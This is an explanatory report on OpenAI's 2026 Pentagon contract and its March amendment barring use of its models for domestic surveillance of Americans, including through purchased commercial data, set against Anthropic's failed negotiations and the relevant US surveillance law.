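# OpenAI's March 2026 Pentagon contract amendment on domestic surveillance and the NSA

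## What had OpenAI agreed with the Pentagon before the amendment?

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, agreed to put its AI models on the classified networks of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon). On 2 March it announced two new clauses for its Pentagon contract, barring the intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, would not use OpenAI's services without a further agreement.

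The new clauses appear in an update at the top of OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the post where the company defended the original deal on 28 February. (The Trump administration and OpenAI call the Pentagon the "Department of War".) The original deal grew out of an earlier, much smaller one.

### The 2025 prototype agreement

In June 2025 OpenAI launched a programme to sell its tools to federal, state and local governments. According to OpenAI (2025), the first project under the programme was a pilot with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, worth up to $200 million. The contract was an other transaction agreement, which the Pentagon uses for prototypes and which is exempt from most of the usual federal procurement rules.

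The $200 million was the most the Pentagon might spend. At signing, it legally committed ("obligated", in procurement language) $1,999,998, or one per cent of that ceiling. HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal award data, still showed about $2 million obligated at the end of March 2026, with the end date extended by a year to June 2027. Public award data can leave out classified work, so OpenAI may have earned more from the Pentagon than this.

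OpenAI described modest uses in health care for service members, data on purchasing, and cyber defence. The Pentagon's notice was broader and covered "warfighting and enterprise domains". Similar agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI followed within weeks. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* quotes contract text that lists intelligence analysis among the areas of work for all four companies.

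Under the 2025 pilot, every use had to be consistent with OpenAI's usage policies. An OpenAI official said in Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) that these policies then prohibited developing or using weapons. OpenAI's rules therefore limited what the military could do with the product, but by early 2026 the Pentagon wanted the law to set that limit instead.

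### Running a model on a classified network

A classified network is a computer network that the government keeps separate from the public internet and opens only to people with security clearances. When someone uses ChatGPT at home, the question travels over the internet to servers OpenAI controls, and nobody can lawfully send a secret document that way. Engineers therefore install a copy of the model on cloud servers inside the classified network, and the questions and answers stay there. The model itself may also need changes, because commercial versions tend to refuse classified material. The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential* describes how Anthropic retrained a version of its model, Claude Gov, to accept such material.

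The arrangement makes it harder for OpenAI to see how the Pentagon uses its models. Only employees with clearances can look at the queries, and otherwise the company relies on automatic filters and the contract. These networks also hold more sensitive material, including intelligence reports and intercepted communications, some of which concern Americans. The same model raises many more questions about surveillance when it is connected to an intelligence database than when it drafts memos on an unclassified system.

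The blogger thezvi wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* (2026) that in early March 2026 Claude Gov was still the only language model running successfully on the classified networks, and that OpenAI's and xAI's models were not ready. So Pentagon analysts had probably not yet begun to use OpenAI's system when the company amended its contract.

### Why Anthropic's talks failed

Anthropic, the OpenAI rival that makes the Claude models, had reached the classified networks first, under a deal that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates to late 2024. Its contracts prohibited the use of Claude for domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the Pentagon asked for unrestricted use of Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop either prohibition.

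The Pentagon had a serious argument that a supplier should not decide, perhaps in the middle of an operation, which missions its software would serve. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., in the lawsuit that followed, notes that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The ruling also describes a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas operation then under way, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

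The Pentagon and Anthropic sounded closer on surveillance than they were. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesperson, said in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in effect replied that this did not reassure him, because existing surveillance law does not account for what AI tools can do. Anthropic's clause added no restriction if the law already forbids every form of mass surveillance the company feared. But if the law lets the government buy records on millions of people and have a model piece them together, the clause was the main obstacle to doing so.

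The last days of the talks suggest that the second possibility was the real one. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5:01 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to accept the Pentagon's terms. That Friday morning, according to a summary of press reports in The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, Anthropic learned that the Pentagon would drop qualifiers such as "as appropriate", which Anthropic's lawyers regarded as an escape hatch. Then the talks broke down over data. The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s Killer-Robot Dispute With the Pentagon* reported that the Pentagon still wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk data collected from Americans. That could include their chatbot questions, search histories, GPS movements and credit-card transactions, all cross-referenced with other details of their lives.

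The New York Times gave a narrower account, which The Decoder also summarises. In that version, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, pressed for permission to collect and process unclassified commercial data, including locations and browsing histories. Anthropic offered to let the NSA use Claude on classified material gathered under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in return for a binding guarantee that the Pentagon would not use the model on commercial data about Americans, but the Pentagon refused.

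These are press accounts of closed negotiations, and the Pentagon has not published its drafts. But the accounts agree on the sticking point, as does thezvi, who used both private and public sources. They are also compatible with Parnell's denial, because an official who does not consider analyzing lawfully bought records to be surveillance could sincerely make both the denial and the demand.

Autonomous weapons seem to have mattered less at the end. Anthropic argued that current models are too unreliable for the job and would endanger civilians and friendly troops, though it did not reject such weapons in principle. The negotiators discussed keeping the model in the cloud and off the weapons, but Anthropic turned this down because a drone can take instructions from a distant data centre over a network. thezvi thinks the parties had nonetheless probably found wording on weapons that both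 could accept.

At 5:14 p.m. on the Friday, Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that shuts a company out of defence work and that the government had never applied to an American firm. The designation remains in force under the appeals court's 2–1 ruling of 25 September 2026, although a federal judge in California had overturned a parallel one in August. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October, and the request was still open on 20 November, when Morse (2026) assessed its chances in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

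### The February agreement

OpenAI's own deal was nearly finished by then. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called Michael on 25 February, and the two had a rough framework within a day. They settled the last details at about 10 p.m. that Friday, and Altman announced the agreement on X. OpenAI said it signed because it thought the US military needed strong AI models and because it wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI companies. To help calm that conflict, it asked the government to offer every company the same terms.

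Observers immediately disagreed about whether OpenAI had won better terms than Anthropic or had accepted terms that Anthropic refused. OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. Jeremy Lewin, a senior administration official, wrote that OpenAI had taken the same compromise that Anthropic "was offered, and rejected", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. Outsiders could not determine which account was right because OpenAI published only two paragraphs of the contract.

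It introduced them with three "red lines", which it said guided its work with the Pentagon:

- no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance;
- no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems;
- no use of its technology for high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens.

These are the company's principles in its own words. The contract language that follows them in the post is considerably weaker.

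The first published paragraph allows the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational needs and established safety protocols. Anthropic had refused to accept that phrase. It lets the Pentagon do whatever the law allows unless another clause forbids it, so most disputes about the contract become disputes about the law. The limits on weapons in the same paragraph also depend on existing rules. They prohibit the AI from independently controlling weapons only where law, regulation or the Pentagon's own policy already requires human control.

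The second paragraph covers surveillance. Any handling of "private information" in intelligence work must comply with a list of named laws and with Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign-intelligence purpose. The Pentagon may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of U.S. persons' private information, a ban the text ties to the same list of laws. The Pentagon also may not use the system for domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act and other law permit it.

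The paragraph adds little to the general permission, because a contract that allows only lawful uses already requires compliance with the Fourth Amendment. Only the ban on unconstrained monitoring might have gone further. But monitoring that follows an agency's procedures and has a stated purpose is constrained, at least on a lawyer's reading, however many people it covers. Neither paragraph contains the words "mass domestic surveillance". OpenAI told readers that the Pentagon considered such surveillance illegal and that the contract explicitly excluded it from lawful use, but it is hard to find that exclusion in the text OpenAI published.

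OpenAI also claimed that the contract holds the Pentagon to the surveillance laws "as they exist today" even if Congress or the president later loosens them. The wording only partly supports this. The weapons paragraph cites a Pentagon directive by its date, 25 January 2023, which could plausibly hold the Pentagon to that version. The surveillance paragraph cites laws by name and gives only the year of enactment for two of them, and lawyers ordinarily read such a reference to mean the law as later amended. Almost all the legal opinions that thezvi had seen rejected OpenAI's claim.

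OpenAI based its case on the contract's wording and on the technical controls and security-cleared staff it would keep around the models. But the contract itself protected against surveillance only as far as the listed laws did.

### What the named laws do

The paragraph names five sources of law:

- The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. For many searches the government needs a warrant from a judge, based on probable cause.
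- The National Security Act of 1947 created the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Council, and it still supplies much of the framework for the intelligence agencies and their reporting to Congress. It says rather little about whom they may watch.
- The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) came after congressional investigators found that intelligence agencies had spied on Americans for years. It generally requires an order from a special court before the government wiretaps someone inside the United States for foreign-intelligence purposes. In 2008 Congress added Section 702, which let the government target foreigners abroad, with the help of US communications companies, without a separate order for each target.
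- Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, governs intelligence work more broadly, including much of the NSA's collection abroad that FISA does not reach. It allows agencies to collect, keep and share information about U.S. persons under procedures that the attorney general approves. A president can rewrite it without asking Congress.
- The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or an act of Congress authorises it. It is a limit on soldiers acting as police, and intelligence gathering mostly falls outside it.

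The February ban on unconstrained monitoring covered only "U.S. persons". Under FISA, that term means citizens and lawful permanent residents (green-card holders), along with most companies incorporated in the country and associations made up substantially of such people. A foreign student in Ohio or an engineer on a work visa in California is not a U.S. person, however long they stay. The student may well have constitutional protection anyway, because the Fourth Amendment protects "the people", which the Supreme Court has read to include foreigners with a sufficient connection to the country.

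These laws still allow a good deal of surveillance of citizens, the largest part of it through what agencies call incidental collection. Suppose the NSA targets an engineer in Karachi who exchanges emails with a cousin in Houston. The agency collects the cousin's emails too, without a warrant naming the cousin, because the cousin is not the target. An agency that collects foreigners' communications on a large scale knows it will collect many Americans' as well. The rules require agencies to limit how they keep and share what they gather about U.S. persons, but don't require them to delete all of it.

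The published February text did not prevent an analyst from asking a model to summarise the Houston cousin's emails if those rules allowed the analyst to read them. The analyst would have been handling private information in compliance with every law on the list. The text also did not mention purchased data, the issue over which Anthropic had walked away.

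## Why did OpenAI reopen the agreement within days?

Purchased data became the main focus of legal objections to the February agreement almost as soon as OpenAI published part of the text. The company said it reopened the contract to make its principles clear, but critics and several reporters thought it was giving way to pressure. The order of events mostly supports their view, though nobody has published a record of how OpenAI made the decision.

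### From Friday evening to Tuesday

On Friday, 27 February, Altman was siding with Anthropic while closing a deal of his own. He had told staff in a memo that OpenAI would also refuse to let its models be used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons (Axios, *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026). He also made clear in the memo that he still wanted ChatGPT used in sensitive military work. That afternoon he told an all-hands meeting that an agreement was emerging, according to Goldman (2026) in Fortune, and a few hours later he announced it on X.

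On Saturday OpenAI published its two paragraphs of contract text. Less than a day after Altman's announcement, President Trump said the US had carried out airstrikes on Iran alongside Israel, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. The public therefore began arguing about military AI while the military was visibly at war.

That evening Altman and two colleagues took questions on X. He conceded that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good" (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships and a former Pentagon official, wrote, "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets," but added that the contract made a ban on mass domestic surveillance a binding condition of use. Boaz Barak, who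 works on AI safety at OpenAI, thought people at Anthropic had "unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff", since any supplier would depend to some extent on how the Pentagon read the terms.

These answers didn't settle much. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, pointed out nobody could tell how firm the limits were without seeing the whole contract. OpenAI said government rules prevented it from publishing the rest because the contract concerned a classified system.

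By Monday morning, 2 March, activists had covered the pavement outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices with chalk messages such as "Where are your redlines?" Axios' *Scoop*, citing people familiar with the pact, reports that Altman went back to Emil Michael sometime before that evening and asked to rework the contract. Altman posted the new language to employees during the day and shared it on X in the evening. By then the two sides had agreed on the wording but had not signed it.

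Some outlets date the post to 3 March because it was already Tuesday in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’* (2026) is time-stamped 2:58 a.m. UTC on 3 March, which was 9:58 p.m. on Monday in Washington.

On Tuesday Altman held another all-hands meeting and called the rush a "mistake", a source familiar with the meeting told CNN. He also told employees that OpenAI would not judge individual military operations. They might think the strike on Iran was good and the invasion of Venezuela bad, he said, but "You don't get to weigh in on that". The Blaze's *Sam Altman says NSA can't use OpenAI* (2026) quotes this remark from CNBC's report.

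### How the government buys Americans' data

The legal objection began with the phrase "private information" in the February text. Under the Pentagon's 2016 manual on intelligence activities, anything the public can obtain "by subscription or purchase" counts as publicly available. A file of phone locations that any advertiser can buy is therefore arguably not private, so the contract's list of laws and its requirement of a foreign-intelligence purpose might not apply to it. Axios likewise reported that the old wording would have left purchased location, browsing and financial data "up for grabs".

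Many phone apps contain advertising software that reports the phone's location, and data brokers collect these reports and sell them in bulk. The files usually identify each phone by an advertising number rather than the owner's name. But if a phone is at one house every night and one office every weekday, a buyer can often identify its owner from a property record.

The government would usually need a warrant to demand the same information from a phone company, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators of robberies around Detroit had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records from his carrier, using a court order that required less than probable cause. Older cases held that people lose constitutional protection for information they hand to a company, but the Court voted five to four not to extend that rule to a detailed record of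 someone's movements.

Whether *Carpenter* also covers purchases is much less clear. The Court called its decision narrow and said it was not considering collection techniques involving foreign affairs or national security. Government lawyers add that the phone company in *Carpenter* had to hand over its records, while a broker sells by choice. The main statute on the subject has a similar gap. It stops phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process, but it does not bind a broker who obtained similar records from a weather app. When OpenAI signed, the Supreme Court had not ruled on whether buying location data counts as a search.

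The Pentagon's intelligence agencies have acted on the permissive reading for years. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, in January 2021 that it bought phone location data and did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant. It kept the American records separate and said it had allowed its staff to search them five times in two and a half years. In a letter Wyden released in January 2024, the NSA confirmed that it bought records of internet traffic, including traffic entirely within the United States. Those records show which computers connected to each other but not what anyone wrote.

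Ronald Moultrie, the Pentagon's intelligence chief at the time, defended the purchases, saying he knew of no law that required a court order for data that foreign adversaries and private companies could buy just as easily. This is the best argument for the purchases, and it has some force, because it would be odd if China's intelligence services could study a file that the Pentagon could not. But the same file is more dangerous to Americans when their own government has it, because a foreign government can't arrest them at home or put them on a watch list.

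A panel advising the Director of National Intelligence also raised concerns about commercially available information in a January 2022 study, which the director's office declassified in June 2023. The panel found that such data now covered nearly everyone. Much of it was so sensitive that agencies could once have obtained it only by targeting a particular person, if at all. The panel also found that the agencies did not know everything they were buying, and recommended that they catalogue it. In May 2024 the director issued a framework that added safeguards for sensitive data but still allowed the purchases. A bill to stop agencies from buying such records without a court order passed the House of Representatives in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

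The purchases have continued. The July 2026 *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office states that the Pentagon regularly acquires vast commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data.

So far, the labour required has partly limited what agencies could learn from this data. Suppose an analyst has separate files of phone locations, websites visited and card purchases. It might take an afternoon to work out that a particular phone belongs to a nurse in Dayton who has visited a cancer clinic, joined two protests and fallen behind on a car loan. Few agencies would spend that long on a nurse they had no reason to suspect. A language model that can search the files and write up the results could do the same for a very large number of people, at little cost per person and without anyone selecting them first.

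Samir Jain, vice president of policy at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, made this argument to Fortune on the afternoon of 2 March, a few hours before Altman's post. In *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026), he said that agencies may lawfully buy data from brokers, that letting AI analyse huge amounts of it could "in effect" be mass surveillance, and that the law neither restricts nor prohibits this. His last claim is slightly too strong, because the agencies' internal procedures place some limits on how they use the data, though the agencies can change those procedures themselves. Brad Carson, a former congressman and under secretary of the Army, took much the same view of current law in comments that thezvi collected.

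Profiles made this way may also be wrong. Wolfie Christl, a researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *OpenAI Blurs Its Mass Surveillance Red Line With New Pentagon Contract* (2026), warned that opaque AI systems, which often work badly, could magnify the harm through errors and bias. If a model attaches someone else's debts to the nurse in Dayton, she'll probably never find out.

Noam Brown, one of OpenAI's best-known researchers, wrote that Mulligan had told him the contract did not cover intelligence work under Title 50, the part of the US Code that governs most of what the CIA and NSA do. Jain agreed that this would reduce the risk but said it "doesn't solve the problem". Nolan explains that the Defense Intelligence Agency does some of its work under Title 10, which governs the military, and could analyse purchased data under that authority. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Leadership Defends Deal With Pentagon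 as Employees Wait in Limbo* reports Mulligan's other assurance, that nothing in US law allows the Pentagon to conduct domestic surveillance. Like Parnell's denial in February, that assurance depends on what counts as surveillance.

### Staff, customers and Congress

OpenAI employees had begun to organise before the company announced its Pentagon deal. An open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided" asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to keep refusing the Pentagon permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* gave an early count of over 450, almost 400 of them from Google employees. Gizmodo found that 96 OpenAI employees had signed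 before the deal was announced. By 10 March the total was nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026).

The 96 is the most significant of these numbers because those people had asked their own leadership in writing to refuse the Pentagon's demands, and the leadership then accepted "all lawful purposes". The larger totals mostly measure support for Anthropic's position, and some of those signatures came after OpenAI had changed the contract.

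A few employees criticised the deal under their own names. Leo Gao, who works on aligning AI systems with human intentions, wrote that OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" and then added "window dressing" to suggest further limits. On Monday morning Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, posted that he did not think "this deal was worth it", and nearly 500,000 people saw the post, according to Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*.

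Opinion inside OpenAI was more mixed than these posts suggest. A current employee quoted in Gold's CNN article *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* said that many colleagues "really respect" Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon. The employee said that many also saw a need to support the government in its competition with China, and objected mainly to the haste and to how the company had explained itself. Some were annoyed that outsiders were treating Anthropic as heroic when it had itself worked with the Pentagon for years.

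The best-known departure came after the amendment. Michigan Public (2026) reported on 8 March that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, had resigned because the company announced the deal before defining its guardrails well enough. Her concerns included surveillance of Americans "without judicial oversight", so the new clauses evidently did not satisfy her.

Customers reacted quickly as well. The figures that most news stories repeated come from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates how people use apps, and Lee (2026) set them out in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. They cover the United States:

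| Measure | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls | up 295% | 28 February, compared with the day before |
| ChatGPT uninstalls, daily average | up 200% | 28 February to 3 March, compared with the previous 30 days |
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's App Store | up 775% | 28 February, compared with the day before |
| ChatGPT downloads | down 13% | 28 February, compared with the day before |
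| Claude downloads | up 37%, then 51% | 27 and 28 February, each compared with the day before |
| Claude's rank in Apple's App Store | from 124th to 1st | 28 January to 28 February |

On 2 March, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT for the first time. OpenAI clearly lost goodwill that weekend, but the percentages make the damage look larger than it probably was, and there is little evidence that it lost many customers. Sensor Tower did not publish the number of uninstalls behind its 295 per cent figure, and it put ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. The number of Americans using ChatGPT fell by 13 per cent on the Saturday but was only 2 per cent lower than a week earlier, so most of the fall was probably the usual weekend dip. Worldwide, daily use of ChatGPT rose by 3 per cent on Monday. Claude's downloads had also jumped on Friday, when OpenAI had barely announced its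 deal, so some of the new users must have come because of Anthropic's refusal.

Congress put less direct pressure on OpenAI before the amendment than later accounts might suggest. On 27 February, Senators Edward Markey and Chris Van Hollen led a letter to Hegseth urging the Pentagon to stop intimidating Anthropic (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2026). On 2 March, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that the rules for such technology needed public discussion. Wyden promised to "pull out all the stops" against the ban on Anthropic. He had some leverage because the Senate would need Democratic votes to renew expiring surveillance powers, as Dennis pointed out in *Senate's Wyden pledges battle over Pentagon ban on Anthropic*. Wyden also warned, in comments quoted by Gizmodo, that AI could turn scattered commercial data into "highly revealing profiles of Americans".

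The senators' letters to OpenAI itself cannot explain the change, because they came after OpenAI announced it on 2 March. On 4 March, Wyden wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to ask whether they prohibited government customers from using their products to analyse commercial data such as locations and web browsing, The Spokesman-Review reports. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, questioned Altman about the rushed agreement in a letter published on 23 March (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Senator Mark Warner and several colleagues sent questions to AI companies on 25 March (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

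### Altman's memo

Altman wrote the Monday memo for employees, then published it on X. Apart from presenting the contract language, he mainly admitted that he had handled the announcement badly. "We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday," he wrote, because the issues were "super complex, and demand clear communication". He said OpenAI had been "genuinely trying to de-escalate things and avoid a much worse outcome", but the result "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He called the episode a good learning experience for higher-stakes decisions to come.

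He apologised for the haste and the impression it left, not for the contract. TechSpot (2026) reports that he still considered the original agreement constitutional and said he would never have signed an unlawful one. He also repeated that the Pentagon should not label Anthropic a supply chain risk and should offer it the same terms. AFP's *OpenAI says to 'amend' Pentagon deal to ensure surveillance safeguards* (2026) quotes him as saying that the technology was not ready for many uses and that in many areas OpenAI did not yet understand what safety would require.

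Altman's claim that he wanted to de-escalate is hard to test. He had already given that explanation on Saturday, so he did not invent it for the memo. But he had started talking to the Pentagon while Anthropic was still negotiating, and his offer gave the Pentagon a replacement supplier when Anthropic most needed it not to have one. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School's Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that the other AI companies had let the administration play them off against one another. thezvi believes that Altman was sincere but that his deal made the conflict worse anyway, which seems the fairest reading of the evidence so far.

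Altman wrote in the memo that he would rather go to jail than follow an order he believed was unconstitutional, according to the paraphrase in Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*. That promise would not have helped much with purchased data, because the Pentagon's lawyers think those purchases are constitutional and the Supreme Court has not ruled otherwise. Altman had also said on Saturday, about surveillance of foreigners, "I don't think this is up to me to decide." thezvi could not reconcile Altman's deference to the government on what the law means with his promise to refuse unconstitutional orders. Perhaps Altman meant that he would defer on disputed questions and refuse only in flagrant cases. If so, the promise did not cover the data purchases that worried his critics, and only a change to the contract could address them.

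In another post that evening, Altman said he had tried to imagine how he would feel the day after an attack on the US that OpenAI could have helped prevent. This was an argument for working with the Pentagon at all, and he didn't withdraw it.

### What OpenAI said and what others inferred

OpenAI presented the amendment as a clarification. In its update, it said that the Pentagon had shared the company's commitment on domestic surveillance throughout the talks, and that the two sides added language "to make our principles as clear as possible". Altman came closer to acknowledging the criticism, writing that there had been "so much focus" on Americans' civil liberties that the company wanted to be especially clear, including about commercially acquired information. The Pentagon also denied giving anything up. An official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about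 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

Reporters described the reopening differently. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the stricter terms followed widespread criticism of the contract's vagueness, and called the company's messaging that week "muddled". In *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*, The Decoder wrote that the retreat probably resulted from a string of weekend leaks about how actively OpenAI had pursued the deal while Anthropic was still negotiating. These are inferences from timing. None of the reports quotes anyone at OpenAI saying that the leaks, the uninstalls or the staff protests made the company reopen the agreement.

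The content of the change is better evidence than its timing that OpenAI was filling a gap in the agreement, not merely restating its principles. On Saturday Mulligan had said that OpenAI could not protect against an agency buying commercial datasets. She may only have meant that OpenAI could not stop the purchase, which is true. But the published text also did nothing to stop the Pentagon from analysing the data with OpenAI's models. By Monday evening OpenAI had a clause that named commercially acquired information. Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher who supported the revised terms, said the original language had left too many questions unanswered, especially about the new kinds of surveillance that AI makes possible.

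Of the possible sources of pressure, employees probably mattered most. OpenAI can replace a user who deletes an app much more easily than a senior researcher who leaves for Anthropic. Altman addressed the memo to employees before showing it to anyone else, and The Information reports that he, Mulligan and Barak had been trying to calm them by explaining the deal in more detail.

The Pentagon's motives are harder to explain. It had let the talks with Anthropic collapse on Friday over commercial data about Americans, and by Monday it had accepted a clause from OpenAI on the same subject. It may have been more willing to compromise after losing its only working supplier on the classified networks, or it may have trusted Altman more than Amodei. Its lawyers may also have thought the new words prohibited less than OpenAI said they did.

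## What do the new clauses prohibit that the old wording did not?

In plain terms, the March amendment prohibits the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to spy on Americans in the United States, even in ways the law might allow. The February wording mostly told the Pentagon to follow the law. Tech Policy Press took that wording as a sign that OpenAI thought complying with the law was enough protection, although the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic implied that the government thinks some domestic mass surveillance is legal.

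OpenAI described the new clauses as "additional language", so the February paragraphs, including the permission for "all lawful purposes", presumably remain in the contract. Lawyers generally treat a specific prohibition as an exception to a general permission. On that reading, the Pentagon may use the models for any lawful purpose except what the new clauses forbid.

### The wording

The amendment has two sentences, one banning surveillance and one explaining how the ban applies to purchased data. The ban begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and mentions the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act and FISA, all of which the February paragraph had already listed. Most readers would take this opening as reassurance that the ban and the laws agree, but a government lawyer might read it as a limit on the ban, a possibility that immediately worried critics.

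Under the new clauses, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance", and the ban protects both U.S. persons and nationals. OpenAI's own red line concerned mass domestic surveillance, but the new ban omits the word "mass", so an analyst who used the model to follow a single journalist around Chicago would break it. The ban also omits the word "unconstrained", which had left the February version with little force.

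The new ban also applies outside intelligence work. The February rule on private information began "For intelligence activities", so a unit that looked into protesters near its base might have argued that the rule did not apply because it was doing security work. The new ban is easier to apply because it doesn't depend on the line between military work under Title 10 and intelligence work under Title 50, which legal scholars find increasingly blurry, according to Fortune (2026).

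The new text is weaker in one respect, because the March clauses cover only what the Pentagon does "intentionally" or deliberately, while the February ban on unconstrained monitoring applied regardless of intent. In everyday speech, those words exclude accidents. If an analyst asks about a foreign arms dealer and the answer happens to include an American customer, most people would not call that intentional surveillance of the customer.

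The word "nationals" adds very few people. FISA's definition of a U.S. person already includes citizens and green-card holders. The added word covers people born in American Samoa, who are usually U.S. nationals but not citizens. Foreigners in the U.S. on student or work visas are still not covered.

The sentence on purchased data begins "For the avoidance of doubt", a phrase lawyers use before explaining something the contract already provides. It then records what the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit". With this unusual wording in the contract, the Pentagon will find it harder to argue later that it understood the limitation differently. thezvi thinks the wording makes the Pentagon's understanding potentially enforceable.

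The Pentagon understands the ban to cover "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring". The three words overlap, and drafters usually list near-synonyms like this to stop anyone from evading a ban by defining any one of them narrowly. The contract sentence containing these words omits "domestic", but it explains a ban on domestic surveillance, so a court could easily decide that it goes no further than that ban and doesn't protect an American living in Berlin.

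The sentence ends with the most important addition, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". According to Nolan, this means data such as phone location records or information from fitness apps. "Use" probably matters more than "procurement" because the Pentagon already owns large files of such data. A rule that banned only buying would have let analysts run the model over everything bought before March. "Identifiable" also helps because it should cover location files that carry no names.

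| | February paragraph | March clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct covered | Handling private information in intelligence work, which must comply with the law; "unconstrained monitoring"; domestic law enforcement, with exceptions | "Domestic surveillance", explained as tracking, surveillance or monitoring |
| Data covered | "Private information" | No limit stated; purchased personal or identifiable information expressly included |
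| People covered | U.S. persons, in the ban on monitoring | U.S. persons and nationals |
| State of mind required | None stated | "Intentionally"; "deliberate" |
| Laws cited | Fourth Amendment, National Security Act, FISA, Executive Order 12333, Posse Comitatus Act, Pentagon directives | Fourth Amendment, National Security Act, FISA, as examples of "applicable laws" |

### The case for the amendment

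OpenAI wrote that the new language made explicit that its tools would not be used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons, whether or not purchased data was involved. Katrina Mulligan added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies could not use the service without a further contract change. On her account, this excluded the offices most likely to hold large files on Americans.

Mulligan's view of the law understated the amendment's importance. When someone on X asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon get or analyse commercially available data at scale, she replied, "The Pentagon has no legal authority to do this." The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) called her statement false, at least according to the Pentagon. Senator Wyden told The Intercept that the Pentagon had for years "both purchased and analyzed vast amounts" of Americans' location,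 browsing and other data.

Because the Pentagon believes it may analyse purchased data, and has done so, the clause against using that data to track Americans adds a real restriction. If Mulligan had been right, the clause would have prohibited something already illegal, which "all lawful purposes" would have excluded.

Brad Carson, the former Army general counsel and under secretary, welcomed a ban on using commercial data about Americans for intelligence because it would go beyond existing law. In comments that thezvi reproduces, he wrote that current law lets intelligence agencies analyse Americans through commercial databases "without recourse", and that language models will "turbocharge" the practice. Carson had no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI, since he co-founded a super PAC that Anthropic partly funds. But his praise depended on the Pentagon carrying out the clause in good faith,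 and in the same comments he sketched how a hostile lawyer could get around it. Within a week he told The Intercept that he did not really trust OpenAI on the subject any more.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more positive. He wrote that the language "seems like a significant improvement" on surveillance, but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons or claim to. As with the February text, he wanted to see the surrounding contract. Without it, he expected the excerpt to reassure only readers who already trusted OpenAI's leaders. He did not blame the company much for the secrecy, because it made some sense to him that a defence contractor could not publish an important contract, and Anthropic had not published its contract either. He hoped OpenAI's employees could see more than the public could.

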